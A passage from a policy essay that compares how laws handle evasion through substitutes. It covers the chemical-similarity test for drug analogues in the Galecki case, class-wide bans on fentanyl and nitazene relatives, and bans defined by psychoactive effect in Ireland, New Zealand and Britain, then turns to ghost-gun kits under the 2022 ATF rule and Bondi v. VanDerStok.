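The subtraction prevents the shared features from counting twice. If A has 40 features, B has 44 and they share 33, the score is 33 / (40 + 44 − 33) = 33/51, or about 0.65. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

Anyone with the same software will get 0.65, but somebody had to choose the features first. The two molecules in the Galecki case show how much that matters. Of the four parts that make up such a cannabinoid, XLR-11 has the same linker and core as JWH-018, a different head, and the same tail except that a fluorine atom replaces a hydrogen. Three simple ways of counting, done by hand for illustration, give these scores:

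| What counts as a feature | JWH-018 | XLR-11 | Shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four parts, where any change makes a part different | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Each atom other than hydrogen, matched by position and bonding | 26 | 24 | 16 | 16/34 = 0.47 |
| The four parts, ignoring the fluorine | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

No chemical fact makes any one of these counts the correct one. Real programs use far more features, which makes the scores finer, but someone still has to choose how to count.

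A court would also need a cut-off. A molecule that scores 0.65 would be an analogue if the cut-off were 0.6 but legal if it were 0.7. The choice depends on how many harmless compounds the legislature is willing to ban to catch the harmful ones, and chemists have no special authority on that. Anyone drafting a similarity clause for AI models would face the same two decisions. The Analogue Act also allows comparison with any drug in Schedule I or II. A prosecutor could score a molecule against all of them and use the highest result, so a given cut-off would cover more molecules than it would if each were compared with only one drug.

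Even a well-chosen score would measure only structure. A small change to a molecule can make it stop working, which pharmacologists call an "activity cliff", so two drugs can score close to 1 although one of them does nothing. The Galecki verdicts did not follow structural similarity either. The jury convicted both men over XLR-11, which scores 0.47 against JWH-018 by the atom count in the table. It acquitted them on the charges about AM-2201, which is JWH-018 with a single fluorine added to the tail and scores 26/27, or 0.96. Jurors give no reasons, and they may have had doubts about the AM-2201 evidence that had nothing to do with structure.

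Congress could write into law the features used to measure similarity and the cut-off score, which would address much of the complaint that the clause is vague. But producers could then calculate the same score and choose a molecule that falls just below the cut-off.

### Whether knowledge gives fair notice

The main legal answer to the vagueness objection is that the government must prove knowledge. Thomas wrote in *McFadden* that this requirement eases vagueness concerns because it narrows what the law forbids and limits prosecutors' discretion. On this view, someone who knows his product is controlled can hardly claim he had no warning. Prelogar and colleagues add that criminal law often requires people to judge matters of degree, such as what counts as a "substantial risk", and that juries routinely weigh conflicting expert testimony. They cite the American Chemical Society's assurance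 to Congress in the 1980s that "substantially similar" was meaningful to scientists. They also quote a 1952 decision under which someone who deliberately goes "perilously close" to forbidden conduct takes the risk of crossing the line.

In 2005 the appeals court in Chicago observed that a defendant can't know for certain beforehand whether a substance is an analogue, because the jury decides that at trial. If so, Felman and colleagues argue, a verdict that he "knew" is a fiction. Thomas noted that if the similarity test is indeterminate, the stricter knowledge requirement that McFadden wanted wouldn't fix it. The same could be said of the requirement the Court adopted.

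The objection is strong against the second way of proving knowledge, where the seller must know of a similarity that experts dispute. It is weaker against the first, where the jury can find that a seller believed the law covered his product, acted accordingly, and was right. That separates Galecki and Ritchie fairly well from the owners of the Gitter Done, but it does much less to protect a careful person who asks for advice. The defendants in *Galecki* wanted to call a lawyer to testify that he had told them XLR-11 was legal, and a chemist to testify that he had told them its structure was not substantially similar. Both men would have refused to testify without immunity from prosecution, which the government would not grant and the judge declined to compel. The knowledge requirement also does little to limit whom prosecutors choose to charge. According to the petition, the government does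 not publish the substances it regards as analogues. Publishing them would give honest sellers notice, but it would also show other sellers which compounds the agency had not yet considered.

The Supreme Court refused to hear *Galecki* on 12 November 2024. Its *Order List* (2024) gives no reasons and notes no dissent in the case. Gorsuch recorded on the same list that he would have heard two New York cases, but noted nothing about *Galecki*. The refusal doesn't decide the legal question. Prelogar and colleagues had argued that the question was losing importance because XLR-11 had been on Schedule I for more than eleven years. The same argument will apply to nearly every as-applied challenge, since the DEA can usually list a drug long before an appeal about it reaches the Court.

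In the government's brief, Prelogar and colleagues say that the appeals courts have uniformly rejected vagueness challenges to the Act, but some of the rulings are firmer than others. The appeals court in New York held in 2019 that its own precedent ruled out the argument (FindLaw). The appeals court in Richmond quoted Gorsuch's doubts in 2018 and rejected the challenge because the defendant had not raised it at trial and no settled law supported it (FindLaw). The brief also cites a 2024 decision from Chicago about furanyl fentanyl. That case concerned a different phrase, "analogue of fentanyl", in a sentencing provision, and the judges were careful to distinguish it from "controlled substance analogue" (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2024).

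The wording of the definition can matter even where nobody has sold an analogue. ILRC's *Appendix A Analog Defense Handout 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers defending immigrants, describes a 2026 ruling by judges of the appeals court that had decided *Galecki*. The judges said that, if the issue came before them, they would find that methamphetamine as California defines it is not a federally controlled substance, because the state defines analogues differently. They have asked California's supreme court whether a state drug statute treats a drug and its analogues as separate offences, and paused the case until that court answers. If the statute does not, some old California convictions may stop counting as drug convictions under federal law.

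### A new trial for each seller

The Justice Department has complained to Congress that analogue trials are burdensome because prosecutors must use expert witnesses to prove in every case that the substance qualifies as an analogue. One jury's finding doesn't bind the next. Federal prosecutors in Texas charged The Gas Pipe, a retail chain that sold Zencense's XLR-11 products, and its owners under the Analogue Act. The jury there acquitted them of all the analogue charges, while the jury in Nevada convicted the manufacturers. In the terms of Kaplow's comparison, the standard stays expensive however often courts use it, because prosecutors must repeat their proof in each trial.

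This burden weakens the deterrent. Courts treat an analogue as a Schedule I drug, so the sentence is roughly the same as for a listed one. The share t in the earlier example therefore depends mainly on how likely a conviction is. If, to use invented figures, prosecutors convict 10% of the people who sell a listed drug and 3% of those who sell its analogue, t is 30%. That is well below the 55% at which switching stopped being worthwhile for the user in that example, and a seller with similar gains and costs would switch too.

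Kau reads the Act as a rule joined to a standard, which helps to explain which substitutes it can reach. The schedules list the drugs that a court may compare with a new one, and the similarity test extends only a certain distance from each of them. Each new listing therefore bans one compound and exposes its chemical relatives to prosecution. JWH-018, for example, has effects like those of cannabis but a dissimilar structure, so the Act was little use against it. After the DEA listed it in 2011, prosecutors could bring cases about XLR-11 as its analogue.

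The clause deals with small changes to a listed molecule but tends to miss drugs from a new chemical family, for which quick listing matters most. Even for small changes, the government would often rather not argue about similarity. Congress made a ban on the whole class of fentanyl-related substances permanent in 2025, according to the R Street Institute, a policy group in Washington. Under a class-wide ban, prosecutors need only show that a molecule fits the description of the class.

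## Banning a whole class, or an effect

Fentanyl is a synthetic painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Doctors prescribe it for severe pain, so it is on Schedule II. Around 2016, illegal producers began making chemical relatives of it faster than the DEA could list them. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), an audit that Congress ordered, reports that an emergency listing of one new relative typically took over a year. On 6 February 2018 the DEA issued an emergency order covering all "fentanyl-related substances" at once, including compounds that nobody had yet made. It based the definition on one that Britain had used since 1986.

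### The fentanyl pattern

The definition starts from the fentanyl molecule, which has a ring of six atoms in the middle. A chain of two carbon atoms runs from one end of this ring, with a second ring at its tip. At the opposite end sits a nitrogen atom that holds a third ring and a small group derived from an acid. A substance belongs to the class if a chemist could get to it from fentanyl by making one or more of these changes:

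- swapping the ring at the tip of the chain for any other single ring;
- attaching extra atoms from a fixed menu, such as fluorine or a short string of carbons, to the chain or the ring at its tip;
- attaching extras from a slightly longer menu to the central ring;
- swapping the ring on the nitrogen for any other single ring of the benzene type, with or without extras;
- swapping the acid group for another of the same general kind.

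Acryl fentanyl, which was common on the street in 2016 and 2017, differs from fentanyl only in its acid group. Para-fluoro furanyl fentanyl has a different acid group and also a fluorine on the phenyl ring attached to the amide nitrogen. An analyst can check either one against the pattern that defines the class without considering its effects on people.

The five changes can be combined. If chemists had only five alternatives for each, there would be six options per change, counting the original, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 molecules, or 7,775 without fentanyl itself. In practice chemists have more alternatives than that, and GAO refers to potentially thousands of substances that the DEA has never identified.

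The pattern also deliberately leaves out some relatives of fentanyl. In 1985 the DEA put benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl on Schedule I because they looked like fentanyl, and a year later it removed them because it had found no evidence that anyone would abuse them. Both have a chain one carbon shorter than fentanyl's, and none of the five permitted changes shortens the chain, so neither fits the pattern. (In 2020 the DEA did restrict benzylfentanyl, but as an ingredient for making fentanyl.) The definition therefore has some basis in pharmacology and is a better proxy for danger than a general resemblance to fentanyl.

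### From a temporary order to a permanent law

The emergency order could last at most three years. To make it permanent by the ordinary route, the DEA needed the health department to assess the whole class against the eight statutory factors. Health officials doubted that anyone could do this for thousands of compounds, most of which did not exist. Congress therefore extended the order by legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) counts ten extensions, the last due to expire in September 2025. Congress's *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), usually called the HALT Fentanyl Act, became law in July 2025 and permanently added the class to Schedule I under the same definition.

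While the class order was in force, the DEA went on listing single fentanyls, including some that the order already covered. This made sense because a compound with its own permanent entry would have stayed banned if Congress had let the order lapse, while compounds that depended on the order would have immediately become unlisted. The health department could also assess single compounds. By March 2021 it had finished 15 of the 16 assessments that the DEA had requested, and all 15 compounds were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. That is reassuring about the pattern, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the class, because police had found these compounds on the street and dealers don't usually stock drugs that have no effect.

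Separate entries matter for medicines too, because the 2025 Act excludes any substance that another schedule lists by name. Remifentanil, which anaesthetists use during surgery, fits the pattern and would be on Schedule I if it were not already on Schedule II. The DEA has listed 31 fentanyls by name that would otherwise belong to the class, and five of them are medicines. The Act also lets the Attorney General publish a list of class members, which would help anyone unsure about a compound. But a compound missing from the list is still illegal if it fits the pattern, so producers can't use the list to work out what they may safely sell.

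### Did the fentanyls go away?

GAO counted reports from the police laboratories that identify seized drugs, comparing the two years before the order with the two years from 2018. Reports of fentanyl relatives that had no entry of their own fell from 7,058 to 787. But shortly before the order the DEA had listed 11 relatives by name, and reports of those no longer counted as "unlisted" in the later period. Putting them back changes the picture:

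| Laboratory reports | 2016–17 | 2018–19 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives without their own listing | 7,058 | 787 | −89% |
| The same, plus the 11 newly listed relatives | 7,058 | 5,852 | −17% |
| All fentanyl relatives and related compounds | 28,464 | 43,967 | +54% |

The second row is only a rough correction, but it suggests that most of the fall came from moving compounds between categories. GAO did not establish what caused the fall. It had only two years of data after the order, and it listed other possible influences, including the listing of individual compounds by name, China's class ban of May 2019, prices, and police priorities.

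The count of new molecules is better evidence that the order worked. The DEA identified 26 new fentanyl relatives in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after, so the rate fell from about one a month to one every two and a half months. The later ones also sold poorly. Police laboratories reported acryl fentanyl alone 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times as often as all 12 later arrivals together. By November 2024 the DEA knew of 38 new substances that met the definition, most of them from isolated reports. This is about what we would expect if the order had removed the incentive to invent new fentanyls, because a new member of the class is illegal from the day somebody makes it.

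The class order on fentanyl's relatives did not necessarily reduce the use of fentanyl. Fentanyl had been a controlled drug for decades, and dealers who gave up on its relatives could sell it instead. American health officials found that deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018 while deaths involving its relatives fell. Between the 2019 and 2024 fiscal years, the number of people sentenced in federal courts for trafficking fentanyl rose from 895 to 3,639, and the number sentenced for trafficking its relatives rose from 126 to 348, according to the Congressional Research Service. The sentencing figures partly reflect what prosecutors chose to pursue, but deaths involving synthetic opioids also kept rising until 2023. Those deaths fell sharply in 2024, but the order had been in force for six years by then, so it is hard to credit the order with the fall.

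Unlike in the substitutions described so far, dealers went back to something the law already banned, because criminal groups could make it cheaply and in large quantities. In the earlier comparison of choices, the ban made switching less valuable, but continuing with the banned drug was still worth more than quitting.

Suppliers changed too. American customs officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl or its relatives arriving from China in fiscal year 2018 and 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669 over the same period. GAO cautions that customs records don't separate fentanyl from its relatives and that the decline from China began well before the Chinese ban took effect. American officials had noticed since at least 2018 that criminal groups were importing ingredients to make fentanyl in Mexico.

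By December 2020, federal prosecutors had used the order in only eight cases. In the 2019 fiscal year, at least 143 of the 194 federal cases involving fentanyl relatives also involved another Schedule I drug, which gave prosecutors an easier charge. If the class definition worked, it did so mainly by deterring producers, which case counts don't measure.

### Nitazenes, then orphines

A class definition covers only drugs built on its core molecule. Nitazenes, synthetic opioids first made in the 1950s as an alternative to morphine, were never marketed because the toxic dose was too close to the useful one. Their core differs from fentanyl's, so no combination of the five changes produces them. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene*, a 2026 paper, attributes their emergence to the restrictions on fentanyl and its relatives. The timing fits,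 since they began to spread from 2019, the year of China's class ban. The explanation is less obvious for the United States, because ordinary fentanyl remained plentiful there.

Governments then went through the same stages with nitazenes as they had with fentanyl. *China clamps down on nitazene-related substances* (Wang, 2025) reports that certain nitazenes were among 46 substances China listed in July 2024. Within a year the country's narcotics office had detected new substitutes for the listed substances, and its deputy head, Shan Yehua, gave this as the reason for controlling the whole category (Wang, 2025, *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances*). China's latest catalogue of non-medical drugs covers 396 named substances and three entire classes (fentanyls, synthetic cannabinoids and nitazenes), according to the Ministry of Public Security's notice *三部门联合发布最新版《非药用类麻醉药品和精神药品目录》*.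 Some accounts wrongly describe the new measure as a ban on ten nitazenes. The nitazene control uses a generic definition and took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the UN drugs office's notice *China* (UNODC, 2025). Britain had adopted a generic definition for nitazenes in January of that year. By then the UN office had recorded 30 different nitazenes.

It is hard to say yet how much this has achieved. *Nitazene Changes*, a public project that tracks nitazenes in American drug samples, warns that its samples come disproportionately from a dozen states, so a drug missing from them may still be on sale.

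Another family, the "orphines", was available before the nitazene ban began. Brorphine, the best known of them, has a central ring like fentanyl's, but the parts attached to that ring are fused together in a way that neither the fentanyl nor the nitazene pattern covers. ChemRadar's *New Substances Added to the Supplementary List of Controlled Non-Medical Use Narcotics* (2024) records that China had already listed brorphine by name in the July 2024 batch. The three classes in the 2025 catalogue did not include orphines, so producers were free to change brorphine as they had once changed fentanyl. Laboratories in Europe and North America have since found relatives of brorphine, including cychlorphine.

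Class definitions slow producers down. Finding a new family of opioids takes more work than swapping an acid group, and dealers and customers have to learn the strength of an unfamiliar drug. But old pharmaceutical research describes many abandoned families that producers can try next.

One solution is to define the banned drugs by their effects. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) describes a 2019 bill that would have put on Schedule I all substances that activate the mu receptor, the site in the nervous system through which morphine works. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have covered nitazenes and orphines without describing their structures.

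In 2012 the US Congress compromised on synthetic cannabinoids by defining five structural families and banning their members only if they also act on the cannabinoid receptor. Health officials told GAO that a similar condition for fentanyls would keep inactive compounds off Schedule I. The DEA replied that nobody would then know whether a new compound was illegal until a laboratory had tested its action. Both points are right, and the choice depends on whether a legislature would rather ban some inactive compounds or leave the legal status of some dangerous ones uncertain until they are tested.

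### Banning whatever acts on the mind

Ireland, New Zealand and Britain went further and dropped chemical structure altogether. Their definitions differ in how strong an effect they require:

| | What counts as psychoactive | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2010 | Stimulates or depresses the nervous system enough to cause hallucinations or a significant change in movement, thinking, behaviour, perception, awareness or mood; or causes dependence | Medicines, alcohol, tobacco, food, drugs already controlled |
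| New Zealand, 2013 | Has an effect on the user's mind, by any means | Medicines, alcohol, tobacco, food, herbal remedies, dietary supplements, drugs already controlled |
| Britain, 2016 | Stimulates or depresses the nervous system and so affects the person's mental functioning or emotional state | Medicines, alcohol, tobacco and nicotine, caffeine, food, drugs already controlled |

The British and New Zealand definitions cover coffee, which is legal to sell only because it is exempt. A law that bans substances by such a broadly defined effect therefore has to list what people may sell instead of what they may not. A producer can't get around the ban by changing the molecule, because a new molecule that has the effect is banned too. The Irish and British Acts were aimed at sellers, and neither made it a crime to possess a substance for personal use, except in British prisons.

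Shops were the easiest target. Ireland had more than a hundred "head shops" selling these drugs in early 2010, and within months of the Act almost all had closed or stopped selling them. National surveys found that the share of Irish adults who had used a new drug in the past year fell from 3.5% in 2010/11 to 0.8% in 2014/15. A European poll found that the share of young Irish people who had ever tried one rose from 16% in 2011 to 22% in 2014, but it was much smaller and measured lifetime use, so it is a poor guide to what happened after the shops closed.

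Convictions were harder to get. By mid-2015 Irish police had secured only four, and they complained that scientists couldn't give them the evidence they needed. Before the British Act passed, the government's official drug advisers had raised the same difficulty, saying that the only conclusive way to prove a substance affects the mind is to give it to people and observe the effect. The British government settled for laboratory tests that show whether a compound acts on the same receptors as known drugs. These tests are workable, but prosecutors again rely on a proxy for the effect that Parliament wrote into the law.

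The Home Office's 2018 review of the British Act found that open sale had largely ended, with over 300 shops closed or no longer selling the drugs, and that use among 16- to 24-year-olds had fallen from 2.6% to 1.2%. Street dealing continued, however, especially to homeless people and prisoners. This agrees with the coroners' records described earlier, in which synthetic cannabinoids remained common until 2021. Registered deaths in England and Wales involving new drugs fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, but rose to 125 in 2018. Britain had also put a new generation of synthetic cannabinoids under its ordinary drug law in December 2016, which makes the Act's effect even harder to isolate.

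British courts then had to decide which substances the Act covered. In 2017 two trials of people selling nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, failed after the defence argued that the gas was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument later that year, but in 2023 the government controlled nitrous oxide by name. The government's advisers concluded in 2016 that poppers, which people inhale for a brief rush, fell outside the definition because they act on blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. Two years later the Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect could count, so the status of poppers became unclear again, which a shopkeeper could hardly have predicted from the wording of the Act.

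New Zealand tried to answer the complaint that such bans treat every drug as dangerous. Its Act let a manufacturer apply for approval by showing that a product posed no more than a low risk of harm. While the system was being set up, a few dozen existing products had interim approval and stayed on sale in about 150 licensed shops. The shops drew crowds and complaints, and in May 2014 Parliament withdrew all the interim approvals. After protests against testing recreational drugs on animals, it also barred applicants from using animal tests to show that a product was safe. Without such tests nobody could realistically show low risk, and no product had won approval by the time the Ministry of Health reviewed the Act in 2018. The coroner's office linked synthetic cannabinoids to between 40 and 45 deaths in the year from June 2017. The scheme might have failed even with animal data, because testing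 would have been expensive and approved products would have had to compete with cheap illegal ones.

### The harmless, the useful and the untested

The strongest complaint against class bans is that they can cover harmless substances that fit the pattern. Human Rights Watch (2021) published a letter from nearly 100 groups objecting that the fentanyl order banned compounds based on structure alone, without checking that they were dangerous. Filter's *Fentanyl-Related Substances* adds that structure can be a very poor guide to a drug's effects, since naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is a close relative of morphine. Naloxone doesn't fit the fentanyl pattern, so the example shows only that a future fentanyl relative might turn out to be beneficial. Still, prosecutors don't have to prove that a compound has any effect, and the 2025 Act applies mandatory minimum sentences to trafficking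 in large enough quantities of any member of the class.

Broad bans also hinder medical research. *Illegal Drugs Laws*, an article by a British researcher, describes a team that was developing legal relatives of the drug MDMA to treat involuntary movements in Parkinson's disease. When shops began selling similar compounds, the government responded with a very broad ban, and the team had to stop because not all its sites could afford the licences. The government also banned hundreds of relatives of ketamine, although researchers were looking among them for a safer treatment for pain and depression.

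American officials answer that researchers can still get permission. The DEA approved all 28 who applied to study fentanyl-related substances in the first two years, with a median wait of 56 days once the paperwork was complete, and it counted 36 registered researchers in November 2024. The agency cites these figures as evidence that the ban had a minimal effect on research. The figures leave out anyone the process deterred from applying, and researchers told GAO that state and university approvals can stretch the process to more than a year. Of the 27 registrations active in 2020, 13 were for ways to detect the drugs and 6 were for work under contract to the DEA, which leaves 8 for independent study of what the compounds do.

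In 2025 Congress relaxed some of the rules for researchers. A scientist already registered to work with Schedule I or II drugs can begin work on a new Schedule I substance 30 days after notifying the Attorney General, and an unregistered scientist should get a decision within 45 days. Both routes are open only to research that federal health, defence or veterans' agencies carry out or fund, or that drug regulators have cleared for testing in people. Colleagues at the same institution can share one registration, and a registered researcher who is already studying a compound when it is added to Schedule I can continue while applying for permission.

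It made no similar concession for removing a harmless compound from the schedule. In 2019 a group of federal agencies recommended pairing the class ban with a quicker way off the schedule. The health department would assess four factors instead of eight, and the DEA would have to act within 90 days on a compound with no potential for abuse. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* would go further and have the government test the compounds one by one instead of banning them as a class. That would spare the harmless ones but bring back the delay that led the DEA to ban the class. A quicker exit seems better, because it keeps the dangerous compounds banned during testing and deprives producers of new opioids of nothing they ought to have. Under current law, a compound in the class can leave Schedule I only through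 an act of Congress or the full eight-factor assessment, and that assessment may be the first time anyone has checked it for harm.

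## Self-built firearms and the unfinished part

A drug producer who wants to get around a ban has to find a different molecule, but some American gun sellers got around federal law with the same gun by leaving the customer to finish making it.

Congress passed the Gun Control Act of 1968 soon after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy, having found that criminals could too easily get guns that police couldn't trace, often by post. Justice Neil Gorsuch explains how the Act works today in the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in firearms needs a federal licence, must keep records of sales, and must run a background check before handing a gun to a private buyer. Makers and importers must also put a serial number on each gun. The check is meant to stop sales to people who may not lawfully have a gun, while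 the number and the records let police find out who bought a gun that turns up at a crime scene. The Act leaves most people free to own ordinary guns but forbids selling them commercially without the licence, the check and the number.

### One part stands for the gun

All these duties depend on the definition of "firearm". The Act defines it to include any weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also includes silencers, destructive devices, and "the frame or receiver" of any such weapon. The frame or receiver is the part that holds the firing mechanism, usually called a frame on a handgun and a receiver on a rifle or shotgun. A finished frame is legally a firearm even on its own, when it can't shoot anything.

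Barrels, triggers, stocks and magazines are not legally firearms when sold separately, so customers can order them without a background check. Regulating the frame is a sensible proxy for regulating whole guns, because every working gun needs one, and it lets owners replace a worn barrel without paperwork. But it also means that anyone who wants to avoid the law has to get around the controls on only one part.

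In 1968 the equipment and materials for making a gun at home cost far too much for most people. Reinforced plastics and 3D printers changed that, and companies began selling frames that still needed a little work, either alone or in kits with the other parts. They argued that an unfinished frame was not yet a frame and that a kit without a finished frame was not yet a weapon, which would have meant they needed no licence, serial numbers, sales records or background checks. Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, says buyers could get kits online without proving who they were. It names Polymer80 as the largest seller for years.

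Sellers have advertised some of these products as "80%" frames, but the statute contains no percentages. When the government was drafting new rules, Small Arms Review, a trade magazine, pointed out that the market's terms appeared in neither the Act nor the regulations.

Police call self-built firearms "ghost guns". They sent about 1,600 of them to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, roughly twelve times as many. The government told the Supreme Court that its attempts to trace their owners had been almost entirely futile. It counted about 45,240 suspected home-made guns recovered from potential crime scenes from 2016 to 2021, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), so 2021 accounts for around two fifths of the total. Some of the growth probably reflects police learning to recognise and report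 these guns, but better reporting probably doesn't explain all of a twelvefold rise.

The buyer's choice is simpler than with drugs because a finished kit is the same kind of gun. So q, the share of the original's worth that a substitute gives, is close to 1, and the main drawback of switching is the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gun bought without a check is worth 100 to a man who would fail one, and that he values an hour of his work at 20. A kit that takes 21 minutes uses 7 worth of work, which leaves him 93 better off. If sellers had to leave six hours of work, that work would be worth 120 and he wouldn't bother. (This ignores the kit's price and the risk of prison for having the gun.) So the government can allow some sales of unfinished parts, as long as it makes sellers stop at a stage where finishing the gun is too much trouble.

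### The 2022 rule and the word "readily"

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, tried to do this with *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022), a rule that the Attorney General signed that April and that took effect in August. It counted a kit as a firearm if the buyer could readily complete or assemble it into a working gun, and an incomplete frame as a frame if someone could readily make it function as one. The rule required sellers to treat both products like finished guns, with a licence, a serial number and a background check, but did not ban either.

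ATF also redefined "frame" to cover parts that house only some of a gun's main components. Many modern guns split those components between two housings, so on a strict reading of the old definition, neither housing qualified. This gap arose without any evasion, because gun designs no longer matched the regulation's description.

"Readily" had been in the Act since 1968, but the regulations had not explained it. The wording that ATF adopted, reproduced in a document on the Vermont Legislature (2024) website, describes a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy" without necessarily being the quickest or easiest. An examiner weighs eight factors:

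- *Time*: how long the work takes.
- *Ease*: how difficult it is.
- *Expertise*: what knowledge and skill it calls for.
- *Equipment*: which tools it needs.
- *Parts availability*: whether the buyer can get whatever is missing.
- *Expense*: what finishing costs.
- *Scope*: how much of the item the buyer has to change.
- *Feasibility*: whether the process would work at all, for example without damaging the item.

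The list is open-ended, and no factor has a fixed weight. But the rule excludes raw castings, forgings and unmachined bodies until they are clearly identifiable as unfinished parts of a weapon.

This test has an advantage over the similarity test for drug analogues, because nobody needs an expert to say whether a finished kit gun resembles a gun. The dispute is about how far the kit is from being finished, and someone can investigate that by giving it to a person who has never seen one and timing them. It is harder to decide how long is too long, and for whom, because an experienced machinist can readily finish things that most people can't.

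In March 2023, less than seven months after the rule took effect, ATF warned the industry that some sellers of partly complete frames appeared to be structuring their transactions or coordinating with others so that the rule wouldn't apply (summarised in Rydberg 2023, *ATF Issues Advisory on Frame/Receiver Final Rule, Warns Against Willful Violations*). If the law judges a kit as a whole, sellers can split it up and let customers buy the pieces separately. That makes the buyer do more of the work, which is partly what ATF wanted. But two websites can divide a kit between them without adding much to the buyer's trouble, so an agency that judges items by how complete they are also has to look at who is selling the other pieces.

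The figures for recovered guns can't show whether the rule worked, because they stop before it took effect. Later counts could also mislead, because guns last for decades. A gun assembled in 2020 might reach the police in 2025, so recoveries could keep rising for years after kit sales collapsed. The rule's legal status also kept changing. In 2023 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, set it aside, holding that a part which someone has yet to complete "is not a frame or receiver", as quoted by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group involved in the case. The appeals court largely agreed.

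### Buy, build, shoot

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 2025 by seven votes to two. Gorsuch's majority opinion focuses on Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained all the parts needed to build a semi-automatic pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes using common tools and publicly available videos.

Gorsuch divides the Act's definition into two requirements, the first of which is that there must be a "weapon". He reasons that words for things people make often cover unfinished versions whose purpose is obvious. People say they bought a table from IKEA when they have only the unassembled parts, and a rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. The Act itself counts a starter gun, which fires blanks at races, as a weapon before anyone has converted it. He also counts a kit as a weapon when its name refers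 to building and shooting it, because its purpose is clear.

The weapon must also be able to fire, be designed to fire, or be readily convertible to do so. The Act includes starter guns by name, although their blocked barrels stop them firing bullets and they aren't designed to. Congress must therefore have thought of them as readily convertible. An earlier court had found that a person without special knowledge could convert one in less than an hour. The Polymer80 kit takes no more time or skill than that, so it meets the test too. The comparison gives the vague word "readily" a benchmark from the statute itself, but it doesn't settle whether an item that takes three hours to finish would qualify.

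The majority reasoned similarly about unfinished frames. Polymer80 sold one that a novice could complete in minutes, and Gorsuch thought an ordinary person would call it a frame. The Act also requires a serial number on the "frame or receiver" of some things that have no finished frame, such as silencers, so Congress can't always have meant a complete part. ATF had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, and the challengers said they didn't object to that practice.

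According to Gorsuch, the challengers' best argument was that Congress knew how to cover collections of parts when it wanted to. The definitions of silencers and destructive devices expressly mention combinations of parts, but the general definition of a firearm doesn't. He agreed that this made the general definition narrower, but didn't think it excluded every kit.

That last step depends on how the challengers had argued the case. They brought a facial challenge, an attack on the rule as a whole. To win, they had to show that the Act reached no kits or unfinished frames, so one clear counter-example defeated them. *The Supreme Court's Illusory Consensus on Ghost Guns*, a commentary in The New Republic, describes this approach as a handicap for the plaintiffs, because the government needed to be right only in some cases. The ruling therefore settles less than its seven votes suggest. Some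 kits may be too incomplete or too awkward to assemble to count as weapons, but Gorsuch did not say where that point lies. He compared the question to the old puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed.

| Item | Work left to the buyer | A "firearm" in federal law? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished frame, alone | Adding the other parts | Yes, the Act names it |
| Starter gun | Under an hour | Yes, the Act names it |
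| "Buy Build Shoot" kit | 21 minutes in ATF's test | Yes, after the 2025 decision |
| Polymer80's unfinished frame, alone | Minutes, then adding the other parts | Yes, after the 2025 decision |
| Kit that lacks essential parts and needs unusual equipment | Long and skilled | Open, and probably not |
| Raw casting or unmachined body | Nearly all of it | No, under the 2022 rule |
| Barrel, trigger, stock or magazine, alone | Nearly all of it | No |

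### Where the limits went

Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented separately. Thomas thought that a weapon must have a working frame and that these kits had none. He also tested the majority's reading against other laws that use the same definition of "firearm". One requires people to transport firearms unloaded, and another lets police officers carry them concealed. Neither seems to fit a box of parts. Gorsuch replied that the definition already includes silencers, which nobody can unload, so any reading produces odd results. That seems right, but it doesn't show how to stop the definition from growing. Thomas and Alito also questioned whether the majority had applied the right test for a facial challenge, which the majority declined to consider because the parties hadn't raised it.

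The challengers had a more worrying example in the AR-15, a very popular semi-automatic rifle that descends from the same design as the military M16. A separate law, the National Firearms Act of 1934, controls machine guns much more strictly, and it covers their receivers as well as complete weapons. If a receiver includes anything that someone could readily turn into one, an AR-15 receiver might be a machine-gun receiver, and its owner might be committing a serious crime. The government assured the Court that AR-15 receivers do not qualify, and the Court added that nothing in its reading of the 1968 Act suggested that ATF could treat them as machine-gun receivers. That is reassuring for owners, but the example shows why a test of convertibility makes people nervous, since whoever enforces it decides how much work is too much for a conversion to count.

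### The bump stock

Nine months earlier the Court had considered the bump stock, a device that needs no finishing. It replaces the part of a semi-automatic rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rifle slide back and forth with its own recoil, so that the trigger keeps meeting the shooter's finger. Courthouse News reported a government estimate that an ordinary semi-automatic rifle fires about 60 rounds a minute and one with a bump stock fires 400 to 800. After a gunman murdered dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, ATF issued a rule classifying bump stocks as machine guns.

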